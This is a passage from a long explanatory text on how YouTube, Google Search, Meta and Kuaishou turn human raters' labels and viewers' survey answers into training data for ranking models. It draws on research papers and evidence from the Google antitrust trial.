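Engineers can observe $r$ and solve for $f$. The researchers used a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 4 to 10 raters judging whether each comment was toxic. It contained 100,696 repeated ratings. Where 55% to 60% of raters had chosen the majority answer, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $f$ was about 0.18. With two possible answers, the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is then

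$$p^{*}=\frac{p-f}{1-2f}$$

where $p$ is the observed share. A comment that 60% of raters called toxic comes out at about 65%. Removing the slips makes the majority somewhat larger, but about a third of raters still hold the opposite view.

The researchers then tested a popular toxicity model against individual raters' primary labels instead of the majority label. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, while precision, already low at 0.527, barely changed.

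A better model would not have solved the problem, because even a model that always predicted the majority's answer would disagree with some individual raters. The researchers scored such a hypothetical model, which would be perfect when tested against ordinary combined labels. Against individual raters' primary labels for toxicity, its precision was 0.774 and its recall 0.494, so it missed about half of the judgements that a comment was toxic. By the same measure, its accuracy was 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles, but 91.1% for recognising objects in photographs and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

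The credibility figure is the closest to YouTube's task but has the weakest evidence behind it. It comes from 26 paid workers' ratings of 50 articles, with no repeated ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the slips from patterns across raters. When they checked this method on comments that the same people had rated at least three times, it closed only 27.4% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy calculated from those people's usual answers.

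Raters can be consistently wrong. Someone who believes that lemons cure cancer will probably give the same answer twice, and the method will count that answer as the person's primary label. The adjusted scores therefore measure how many people would accept a model's decisions. That is close to what a platform wants to know about toxicity, but for medical misinformation the platform also wants to know which raters are right.

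People judging toxicity may also disagree more than raters who have studied Google's manual, but raters with written rules still disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, and another in which experienced moderators of a Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts.

### Choosing whose ratings count

When raters disagree because they hold different views, a majority vote adopts the view more common among them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing openly whose views count. Its model predicts how each rater would judge a new comment. An engineer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

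"Jury Learning" trained a model to predict individual raters' scores, using 107,620 comments that five people each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The standard model had predicted their scores less accurately than those of Asian or white raters, which could not be seen from its overall average error.

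The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse the juries of 16. Compared with the original pool of raters, those juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using them instead of a standard model changed 14% of the classifications, but some of the changes may have come from the new model's better predictions rather than from the choice of jurors. The 14% also isn't evidence that the new decisions were better, because the moderators chose the standard for judging them when they chose the jury.

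YouTube would presumably choose the mix of raters itself. It would have to record personal details such as raters' race and politics, and decide whether a video about vaccines needs more raters who are doctors, parents or people who distrust doctors. A majority vote avoids that decision, but the firms that recruit the raters still determine who forms the majority.

### Lay panels and professional fact-checkers

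Using experts does not remove disagreement either. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professional fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, largely because they seemed likely to be misleading or were spreading widely. Given the options true, misleading, false and can't tell, all three fact-checkers agreed on 49.3% of the articles and each gave a different answer on 8.7%. Their kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.38. Their more detailed accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles. Discussion during a trial round showed that the fact-checkers had reasons for their differences.

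The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who read only the headline and opening of each article and spent about 36 seconds per article. The researchers formed panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When people could see who had published the article, the average of eight lay ratings correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, not significantly below the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. With 22 lay ratings, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rose to 0.66. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

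The comparison somewhat favors the lay panels, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to match than any one fact-checker's ratings. Even so, lay raters did far better as a group than their individual ratings would suggest. Using the most accurate lay raters did not significantly improve large panels, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

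When fact-checkers were unanimous, panels of 26 lay raters scored a true article higher than one that was not true at least 90% of the time. The panels did so 74% to 78% of the time when fact-checkers disagreed. A lay panel is therefore a cheap substitute for experts mainly on articles that experts find clear. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) reviewed later research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and remained optimistic about crowds, though several of them had also worked on the 2021 experiment.

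Raters can read a headline in seconds, but they would have to watch eight minutes of video before reaching the nurse's claim. The American panels also relied on a rough balance between two parties. Allen and colleagues warned that, elsewhere, a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true. They could not check how Facebook had chosen the articles.

### One value or the whole spread

One argument for a single consensus value is that raters are supposed to apply Google's standard, not vote on what it should be. If one rater accepts a false election date, the label should not treat the date as partly true. Nine ratings are also too few to measure disagreement reliably. If 60% of all raters would call a video borderline, a panel of nine will include four or fewer who do so 27% of the time and seven or more 23% of the time. A platform that treated every split as meaningful would therefore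 often be reacting to chance.

The reason to keep the spread of ratings is that a recommender can demote a video slightly, whereas removing it requires a yes or a no. Allen and colleagues recommend lowering articles in proportion to their accuracy scores, so that two nearly identical articles aren't treated very differently because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. A majority vote discards the spread, giving a five-to-four split the same label as a unanimous panel.

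Individual ratings can help predict the consensus. In the jury experiment, Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 550 panels of ten people. Its predictions of a panel's average toxicity score were off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard model. Part of the advantage came from information about who was on each panel, which matters when a few strict raters can move the average.

The stronger practical reason to store each rater's individual ratings is that a platform cannot recover them from a consensus label. If it keeps them, it can recalculate the consensus later to correct for a rater it discovers was strict, or to give doctors more weight, without paying anyone to watch the videos again.

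*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends assigning more raters to items likely to divide people and fewer to clear ones. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement moderately well from the items alone, but they often underestimated it when raters split into opposing camps. Relying on the prediction alone would therefore leave some of the most contested videos with too few raters. A platform could instead start with three raters per video and add more if they disagree.

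For the nurse's video, the dispute should determine who gives the extra opinions. Doctors can assess whether most patients could safely stop their tablets in three months, but twenty more people without medical training would add little. Doctors are no better than other people at judging whether her joke is insensitive. A larger panel could show how many people find it insensitive, but YouTube would still have to decide how many are enough to demote the video.

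## Training a model to predict the raters' judgement

A platform can use the labels for the nurse's video and thousands of others to train a model to predict the labels of videos no rater has watched. The model's first guesses are poor. Software compares each guess with the label, adjusts the model to make its next guess slightly better, and repeats this many times. YouTube has described this stage only in outline, but the method is standard enough to explain in general terms. The evidence about Google Search is firmer, because the American antitrust case against Google made public internal documents and sworn testimony about its ranking models.

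### Choosing which videos to rate

A random sample resembles the site as a whole, but it is an expensive way to find something rare. If 1% of videos are borderline, 10,000 random videos will include about 100 borderline ones. With nine opinions per video, ten minutes per opinion and pay of $15 an hour, the raters would cost $225,000, or $2,250 for each borderline example. From those 100 videos, the model would have to learn to recognize miracle cures, election hoaxes and every other kind of borderline content, in every language on the site. Perhaps one or two would concern blood pressure. If only 0.1% of videos were borderline, the sample would contain about ten.

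Platforms can find more borderline examples by searching where they are likely to be, such as among videos that viewers have reported or that an earlier model scored as suspicious. If 20% of the videos in such a pool are borderline, rating 10,000 of them will yield about 2,000 examples for the same money. Engineers can also send raters the videos the current model is least certain about, which is called active learning, because a label improves the model little if the model already predicted it confidently.

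If an earlier model selects the videos for rating, it may give a low score to a new conspiracy theory with its own vocabulary. No rater then sees the theory, and the next version of the model has no examples to learn it from. Spending part of the budget on random videos gives only weak protection against this, because 2,000 random videos would contain about 20 borderline ones. The random videos also show how common borderline content is, which a targeted pool cannot.

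Google Search has a similar difficulty with unusual queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the antitrust case against Google cites a comparison of 3.7 million distinct query phrases on Google and Bing, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Raters can cover only a tiny part of this range of queries, and a model has to generalise to the rest.

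### What the model can see

The model takes numbers as input, so engineers first convert each part of a video into numbers. One network can turn the title, description and transcript into lists of numbers like those used in retrieval, and others can do the same for still frames and the soundtrack. In the nurse's video, the transcript contains the claim from the ninth minute, the soundtrack contains the tone of her joke, and the frames may show a uniform. Engineers can also add facts about the channel, such as its age and the labels on its earlier videos.

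Channel history is useful because a channel with 20 borderline videos will probably upload another. But it can lower the score of a careful video from that channel, or raise the score of a misleading video from a channel with a good record.

Raters may use evidence that the model doesn't receive, such as what other people have written about a creator. The model can then predict the effect of reputation on ratings only from features that tend to accompany it, such as studio lighting or a confident voice. It might be accurate on average but still underrate an eminent doctor who films with a cheap webcam.

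The model can also receive evidence that a rater missed. It gets the full transcript, while Ben, short of time, may have skipped the ninth minute. If most of the panel skipped it too and the video's label is "harmless", the model learns to treat the nurse's claim as harmless.

### Turning labels into corrections

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how far a prediction is from the label. For a yes-or-no label, engineers usually use cross-entropy:

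$$L=-\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the label is "borderline" and 0 if it is "harmless", and $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the label is "borderline". If the nurse's video has the label "borderline" and the model predicted 0.2, the loss is

$$L=-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$$

The software then changes the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, with the largest changes when a prediction was confident but wrong. Here, the change raises the prediction for this video and for videos with similar inputs.

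A platform that keeps the spread of ratings can use it to set the label $y$. If four of nine raters called the video borderline, engineers can set $y$ to 4/9 instead of rounding it down to 0, and the loss will be lowest when the model predicts 4/9. The same formula works for survey models, with viewers' answers as labels.

If raters compare two videos instead of scoring each one, engineers can use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each video a score $s$ and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that raters will choose A over B:

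$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If raters are choosing the more trustworthy video, and the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the predicted probability that they choose A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}}\approx 0.69$$

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the raters' choice. It is 0.37 if they chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, and training adjusts the two scores to reduce it.

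Comparisons alone cannot show the score at which to start demoting videos, because adding 5 to every video's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A smaller set of videos that raters have scored individually can provide that threshold.

### How shared mistakes survive training

Both formulas compare the model's prediction with the raters' answer, not with the truth about the video. If 100 videos give the model the same inputs, and the raters labelled 30 of them borderline, cross-entropy is lowest when the model predicts 0.3 for each.

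Doctors might have called 60 of those videos borderline. A model that predicted their 0.6 would have an average loss of 0.79 on the raters' labels, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicted the raters' 0.3. Training would therefore move the prediction away from the doctors' better medical judgement and towards the raters'. More ratings from the same people would only make the model's estimate of the raters' answer more precise.

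Independent slips do much less damage than mistakes that raters share. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, a clearly borderline video gets the label "borderline" 90% of the time and a clearly harmless one gets it 10% of the time. With enough examples, the model still scores borderline videos higher than harmless ones, though its predictions are less extreme. When raters share a mistake, such as trusting anyone in a white coat, the wrong labels follow a pattern that the model can learn.

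Google has noticed such patterns among its search raters. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, Oard (2023), an expert witness for the plaintiffs, quoted internal Google documents from 2018 and 2021. According to these documents, raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge how popular something is, and undervalue recent results when a query calls for them. Oard selected the passages to support one side of a lawsuit, but Google employees wrote them.

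One of Google's examples is the query "nice pictures". On the day of an attack in Nice, France, people typing it mainly wanted news and photographs from the city. A rater who doesn't know when the query was typed could easily prefer a page of attractive photographs. Google can partly compensate with Instant Glue, a system that collects clicks and other user behaviour from the previous 24 hours with a delay of about ten minutes.

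That correction works because users know what they meant by a query. But YouTube could not tell from viewers' clicks that its raters had accepted a false medical claim, since the viewers may have accepted it too.

Google's engineers also recognised that a model could learn the raters' habits without learning what users need. DeepRank is a search model that examines the order and context of words. An internal newsletter, which a lawyer read out at the trial, credited it with learning the common sense that raters "rely on to guesstimate relevance". But it said the model was not nearly large enough to learn all the world knowledge needed to represent users' preferences.

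### Testing, calibration and scoring

Before using a model, engineers test it on labelled videos that they kept out of training, because it could do well on the training videos by memorising their labels. Splitting the videos at random may not be enough. If 32 of the nurse's 40 videos are in the training set and the other 8 are in the test set, the model can predict the ratings of those 8 by recognising her channel. It is safer to hold out whole channels, and to test on videos from after the training period, because the model will have to score videos on subjects that did not exist when it was trained.

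The same kind of raters label both the training videos and the test videos, so a good test result shows that the model can predict those raters' answers on new videos. If the raters make the same mistake in both sets, the test will not reveal it. To find such mistakes, the platform needs other people, such as doctors, to label at least some of the test videos.

Engineers also check calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match how often the label occurs. If a model gives 1,000 held-out videos a probability of about 0.3, raters should have labelled roughly 300 of them borderline. If they labelled only 150, the model's probabilities are too high. The model can still rank the videos in the right order, so a test of ranking alone would miss the problem.

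Targeted sampling is a common cause. In the pool described earlier, 20% of videos were borderline, compared with 1% of the whole site. A model trained on that pool learns to expect far too many. Engineers can correct its predictions by working with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

$$\text{corrected odds}=\text{predicted odds}\times\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.20/0.80}$$

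A prediction of 0.8 has odds of 4. The corrected odds are about 0.16, a probability of 14%. A ranking system that treated the uncorrected score as a probability would penalise the video almost six times as heavily as it should.

The correction assumes that the harmless videos in the pool resemble harmless videos elsewhere, but the pool probably contains an unusually high number of harmless videos that look suspicious. A random sample of rated videos is a better check. Engineers can use it to fit a simple curve that converts the model's scores into observed frequencies.

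A model can be well calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups if its errors cancel out. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 videos a 0.3 probability of being labelled borderline, and raters apply that label to 100 of the 500 English videos and 200 of the 500 Portuguese ones. The overall rate matches the prediction, but the model overestimates the probability for English videos and underestimates it for Portuguese ones.

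The finished model then scores every video on the site. Unlike a click prediction, a video's quality score does not depend on the viewer, so the platform can calculate it once and store it until the uploader edits the title or engineers retrain the model. This is efficient, but one wrong score can affect the video's position in every viewer's feed. The platform decides separately how high a score must be before acting on it.

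### What "not directly" means at Google Search

Google says on its help page about raters that it uses their responses to evaluate changes, "but they don't directly impact how our search results are ranked". Tucker gave the same assurance for the edition of the guidelines dated 16 November 2023. A day earlier, Oard showed the court a table of six ranking components that learn from ratings. He adapted it from a slide used by Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, so the descriptions did not come from Google's opponents.

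| Ranking component | How Google uses ratings |
|---|---|
| Navboost, which records what people clicked after each query | To choose the settings that produce the best-rated results |
| RankBrain | To fine-tune the model |
| DeepRank | To fine-tune the model |
| QBST, which identifies words that relevant pages should contain | To train the step that feeds it into the ranking |
| Term Weighting | To train the step that feeds it into the ranking |
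| RankEmbedBERT | As training data, together with documents, queries and click logs |

*January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes from the litigation, explains that RankEmbed turns the query and the page into separate lists of numbers and compares them, much as Instagram does with users and posts. At the trial in October 2023, Nayak agreed that the later version, RankEmbedBERT, learns from click and query data and that Google then fine-tunes it on raters' scores.

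The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this account in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies in the case. On page 154, the court names raters' scores and a percentage of 70 days of search logs as the main data for both versions. The public version redacts the percentage, but the court later calls the data a "small fraction" of Google's traffic. The notes of Nayak's call instead mention a sample from a single month, perhaps because they describe a different version or training run.

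In a passage that Southern quotes in Search Engine Journal, Sullivan wrote that pages "are not assigned ratings as a way to determine how well to rank them". Read narrowly, this assurance from Google is compatible with the trial evidence, which describes ratings being used to train and tune the components that rank pages.

The help page wrongly suggests that ratings are used only for tests, because it contrasts evaluating changes with affecting the ranking. Google's overview of the guidelines is more misleading, because it says that ratings don't directly affect how a page appears and "instead" help the company measure its systems, when they do both. The help page does mention that raters help to improve Google's systems by categorising information, but its examples are mild, such as identifying a page's language. Google was more candid in the July 2022 guidelines, in the sentence Marie Haynes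 quotes about supplying examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

Even the narrow reading may need a small qualification, because a page's rating could slightly change that page's own score. This could happen if the page is among the training examples, since large models sometimes memorise part of their training data. The court record does not show whether it does.

The record also does not show how much ratings influence the final order. RankEmbed is one signal among many, and according to the notes of Nayak's call, there are over 100 raw signals. The court ordered Google to share some of the click data behind RankEmbed with competitors, but the plaintiffs had conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores, so outsiders still cannot check those scores for systematic mistakes.

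### When ratings are both the lesson and the exam

Google also uses raters' judgements to calculate its main measure of search quality, information satisfaction (IS), on a scale from 0 to 100. To explain the scale, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's results would lower the score by about half a point. In the comparison Fox presented, Google scored 3.9 points higher than Bing.

Oard argued that this lead was inflated because Google trained its ranking components on IS ratings and Bing did not, which he called "teaching to the test." He was questioned about this claim in cross-examination (transcript, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023). His slides do not estimate how much of the lead came from training, but the objection is sound in principle. Keeping the test pages out of training would not resolve it, because a model that has learned the raters' preferences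 will benefit from them on new pages too.

Fox's main experiment has a related weakness. To find out how much Google depends on user data, he had six ranking components retrained with less of it. The IS score changed by only 0.11 points, slightly less than the margin of error. Oard replied that IS doesn't capture everything user data contributes. For example, if raters undervalue recent pages, a test based on their ratings will understate the value of the clicks that help Google find those pages.

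Whether raters see mobile or desktop results can also affect the scores. When a lawyer asked Fox whether he knew what the gap with Bing would be if raters saw desktop results, he replied that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile. According to an internal document from August 2020, Google was "comparable to Bing" on desktop. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached a similar conclusion about desktop but found Google significantly better on mobile.

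The best result can depend on the device. Nayak gave the example of "Bank of America", where people on phones more often want the nearest cash machine and people on desktops more often want to log in to their accounts. He recalled an older study in which about 6% of queries leaned towards mobile and another 6% towards desktop, with the rest roughly the same on both. Google's ranking also takes the user's device into account. Using only mobile ratings therefore probably causes errors on a minority of queries. Fox was an outside expert describing Google's experiments, so the ratings used for training may not all have been mobile ones.

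### Less user data, but not none

Older parts of Google's search engine mostly memorise. Navboost, for example, draws on 13 months of clicks. Newer models such as RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed generalise, so they can estimate whether a page suits a query even if few people have ever typed that query.

Models that generalise need less user data. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited testimony that older systems used up to a trillion examples and newer ones about a billion. In 2025 it wrote that Google trains RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models, with better results. But the court also found that Google designed the newer models with user data and continued to train them on it. The newer models had not replaced Navboost.

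These documents do not show whether ratings became more important as the amount of click data fell, because none of them gives the number of ratings or compares their influence with that of clicks. According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and are a poor guide to a good user experience. Google also found that an early click signal was biased by a link's position on the page. Ratings and clicks have different faults, which is a good reason to train on both.

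Generalisation has limits too. The court credited RankEmbed with improving answers to rare queries in particular, but according to the notes, it can perform poorly on them. Both may be true if earlier systems were worse. The models described at the 2023 trial may work differently now, because in early 2025 Google was redesigning its search engine to give large language models a bigger role.

### What the search evidence shows about YouTube

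None of this is direct evidence about YouTube's recommendations. RankEmbed predicts whether a page suits a query, while YouTube's model for borderline content has to predict whether raters would consider a video misleading, intolerant or harmful. The trial record does not show how YouTube chooses videos for rating, which inputs or loss it uses, how many labels it has, or whether its raters watch on phones. The figures of 70 days of logs and a small fraction of traffic are for a search model, so they can't be used to estimate the size of YouTube's training data.

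YouTube says that it trains on ratings, so the more useful evidence from the trial is Google's own list of what its search raters tend to miss. YouTube's raters learn from the same manual, and people who struggle with technical queries will probably also struggle with a video about drug interactions. YouTube can have doctors rate such videos. Where only general raters have labelled a video, the model will learn to repeat their mistakes, and the ranking may then favour the videos that benefit most from those mistakes.

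## Training on viewers' own survey answers

Platforms want viewers' own survey answers because no rater can tell YouTube whether a particular person enjoyed the nurse's video. They want these answers even though raters study a 182-page manual and take a test before they judge anything, while viewers see one question on the screen, usually about a video they have just watched, and most ignore it.

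A survey model learns from these answers much as a quality model learns from ratings, but each answer records one viewer's opinion. Raters should all apply Google's standard, so a platform has reason to combine their scores. If one viewer loves the nurse's video and another finds it dull, both answers are accurate. The model therefore needs information about the viewer as well as the video, and its prediction for the same video varies from person to person. Viewers also have no manual, so the wording of the question has to make clear what they are judging.

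### Valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It asks those who give one or two stars why the rating was low, and those who give four or five can say, for example, that the video was inspirational or meaningful. According to YouTube, only videos with four or five stars count towards valued watch time. If someone gives five stars to a 10-minute video and three stars to a 20-minute one, 10 of the 30 minutes count.

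A model predicts how viewers who did not answer the survey would have rated a video. YouTube has not explained how it converts these predictions into minutes. One natural method would be to multiply the chance of a high rating by the video's length in minutes, so that a 60% chance for a 20-minute video adds 12 minutes.

YouTube tests the model on survey answers held out of training. These answers also come from people who chose to respond, so the test can't measure how accurate the predictions are for viewers who didn't.

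### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

Researchers at Google also used predicted survey answers to train a recommender through reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions (here, which items to recommend) that earn a high total reward. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* that a reward based only on engagement would teach the system to pursue only engagement. In more than two million surveyed interactions, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings.

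Their reward multiplies engagement by the predicted probability that the user is satisfied, meaning that the user would give four or five stars:

$$R=R_{\text{engagement}}\times R_{\text{satisfaction}}$$

Suppose a user watches two videos for ten minutes each, and the model predicts satisfaction of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. Multiplying minutes watched by predicted satisfaction gives rewards of 9 and 7. The peer-reviewed version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports that this method reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Setting the reward to zero whenever the prediction was below 0.75 worked better. The two videos would then get rewards of 9 and 0. However, small prediction errors near the cutoff can change the reward greatly, since a prediction of 0.76 gives 7.6 and a prediction of 0.74 gives 0.

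The researchers tested the system for over a month on a large, unnamed platform, in a model that retrieves candidates for a later ranking stage. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are the most convincing because the satisfaction model had not trained on them. The main measure, "satisfied engagement", rose by 0.23%, but it depends on a different model's predictions of survey answers. If both models learned from the same unrepresentative group of respondents, they may share its bias.

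In the same paper, a model given only the user's history and context predicted survey answers as well as one given only the item, its creator and the time spent on it. A model given both did best. The first result raises a doubt about survey models in general, because some of their accuracy may come from identifying which users are generous with stars, just as some raters are lenient. That information doesn't help the platform choose between two videos for the same person.

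### Who answers, and how to correct for it

Only about 2% of the people who saw the survey in Christakopoulou and colleagues' study answered it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, the platform with the six-stage funnel, shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views.

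People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found in a large set of Google surveys that satisfied people were more likely to respond. A model trained on the raw answers would tend to overestimate how satisfied the people who didn't respond are.

The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting. A platform estimates the probability that each person will answer, called the propensity, and gives each answer a weight of

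$$w=\frac{1}{P(\text{answer})}$$

Suppose a platform shows 1,000 surveys, half to frequent viewers and half to occasional ones:

| | Frequent viewers | Occasional viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 500 | 500 |
| Answers received | 50 | 10 |
| Probability of answering | 10% | 2% |
| Satisfied answers | 40 | 4 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 50 |
| Satisfied viewers after weighting | 400 | 200 |

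In the raw answers, 44 of 60 people are satisfied, or 73%. After weighting, the estimate is 600 of 1,000, or 60%. In training, engineers multiply the loss for each answer by its weight, so that answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply have more influence on the model.

Traverse and colleagues trained one network to predict both whether a user would answer a survey and how satisfied the user would be. Its satisfaction estimates improved for groups with low response rates and did not get worse for the others. In live tests, satisfaction was also higher when the platform ranked items with these predictions. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar correction that TikTok uses. The number of surveys a person has submitted before is one of the most important inputs to TikTok's model of who will answer.

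Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in the same group who don't. In the example, 4 of the 10 occasional viewers who answered were satisfied, so the weighted estimate counts 200 of all 500 as satisfied. But if only 100 were satisfied, and 4% of them answered compared with 1.5% of the other 400, the survey would produce the same ten answers. The true overall satisfaction rate would then be 50%, and the platform could not detect the error from its survey data, because the data don't include the opinions of viewers who didn't answer.

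Large weights also make the estimate less stable. If one occasional viewer presses the wrong button, the weighted estimate moves by five percentage points, while the raw figure moves by less than two. Engineers can limit the largest weights, but doing so corrects less of the bias.

Another bias depends on when the survey appears. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer reflects actual viewing. As a result, it gets no answers from people who dislike a video immediately and swipe away. In a study described below, Meta instead showed surveys at random, including after videos that people had skipped. This gives a more complete sample, but some of the answers are about videos that people barely saw.

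### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model for Facebook Reels, its short-video service. Each day Meta selects some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then converts them into a yes-or-no label for training.

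Thousands of answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. Meta therefore keeps the main model and trains a small layer on top of it. This layer takes the main model's predictions about users' behaviour, along with some new features, and estimates the probability that the video matches the viewer's interests. It might learn, for example, that a long predicted watch is weaker evidence of interest when the viewer is unlikely to like or share the video. The layer needs relatively few examples because it builds on predictions the main model already makes.

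Meta compared UTIS with the hand-written rule it had previously used to infer interests:

| Measure | Earlier rule | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed views counted as a match. In 1,000 such views, the rule would have labeled about 370 as matches, about 180 of them correctly, while UTIS would label about 410, about 260 of them correctly. The improvement is substantial, but the rule was a weak baseline. Answering "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the rule. UTIS also had the advantage of being trained on the kind of answer that Meta used to test it.

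In late ranking, the UTIS score is one input to the value formula. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and videos with a low one move down. Meta also uses UTIS earlier, to revise its profile of each user's interests and find more candidates that fit. Some retrieval models train on UTIS predictions as labels. This spreads the benefit of a few survey answers to many more videos, but it also spreads UTIS's mistakes. If a mistake causes retrieval to miss a video, that video never reaches the later models that might have ranked it highly.

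Meta ran an A/B test of UTIS, randomly assigning over 10 million users to either the current system or one that used UTIS. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and integrity violations fell by 0.34%. Because the model was built to improve survey ratings, the rise in engagement is better evidence of whether people's behaviour changed. Meta's post doesn't give the length of the test or margins of error.

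Li and colleagues argue that models trained separately on surveys adapt too slowly to new answers. Their system at Kuaishou updates continuously and gives survey answers their own small set of parameters inside the ranking model. The main ranking task can use these parameters, but training on the much larger volume of clicks and watch time can't overwrite them. The system also learns from pairs of videos in which one received a better survey answer than the other.

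In a seven-day test on 5.1% of the main traffic in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The test compared the whole system with Kuaishou's existing model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating continuously.

### Asking whether people will return

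*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares three questions that Meta asked users of a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Each question had five possible answers and appeared in a separate survey.

| Measure | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like this | 63,708 |
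| Interest Matching | To what extent the video matched their interests | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | Whether the video was worth their time | 76,263 |

The researchers weighted the answers for non-response using people's age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. The differences in these characteristics were small after weighting, but respondents may still have felt differently about the videos than people who ignored the survey.

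The three survey questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Intention to return correlated at 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching. These figures compare each person's average answers within a type of content, not answers about the same video. Intention to return was more closely related to Worth Your Time for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and to Interest Matching for celebrity, technology and fashion videos.

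The researchers also found that answers about returning had little relation to clicks, likes and other engagement, and took this as evidence that the survey adds information. Li and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that Kuaishou's survey is valid because satisfied people watch and interact more than usual. Both arguments are reasonable up to a limit, because answers that matched behaviour perfectly would add nothing, while answers completely unrelated to it would give a platform reason to wonder what they measured. Neither comparison shows that the answers reflect what is good for the viewer.

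Only the question about returning helped predict who came back the next day. A model with detailed information about each user's recent and past activity was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83.0%. Adding the Worth Your Time answer left it at 78.0%, and adding the Interest Matching answer gave 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement. For users with little history on the platform, the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.0%.

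An improvement of five points from one answer is large, but the answer may reflect the person more than the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably choose "very likely" after almost any video, and will probably return. The model already had 28 days of activity data on such habits, but the answer can also reflect the person's plans for tomorrow. For ranking, the platform needs to know whether one video makes the same person more likely to return than another video would. Predicting who returns cannot show this, so the experiment on the live ranking is better evidence.

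For that experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict any user's answer for any video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. Videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 received a fixed boost, while those below 0.38 received a penalty that grew as the probability fell. A video at 0.10 lost three and a half times as much as one at 0.30. Videos in between kept their original score.

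The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of positive predictions were right, but accepted 60% for negative predictions. About 40% of demotions would therefore be mistakes, judged by the survey answers. The penalty is small for predictions just below the threshold for demotion, which limits the damage from some of these mistakes.

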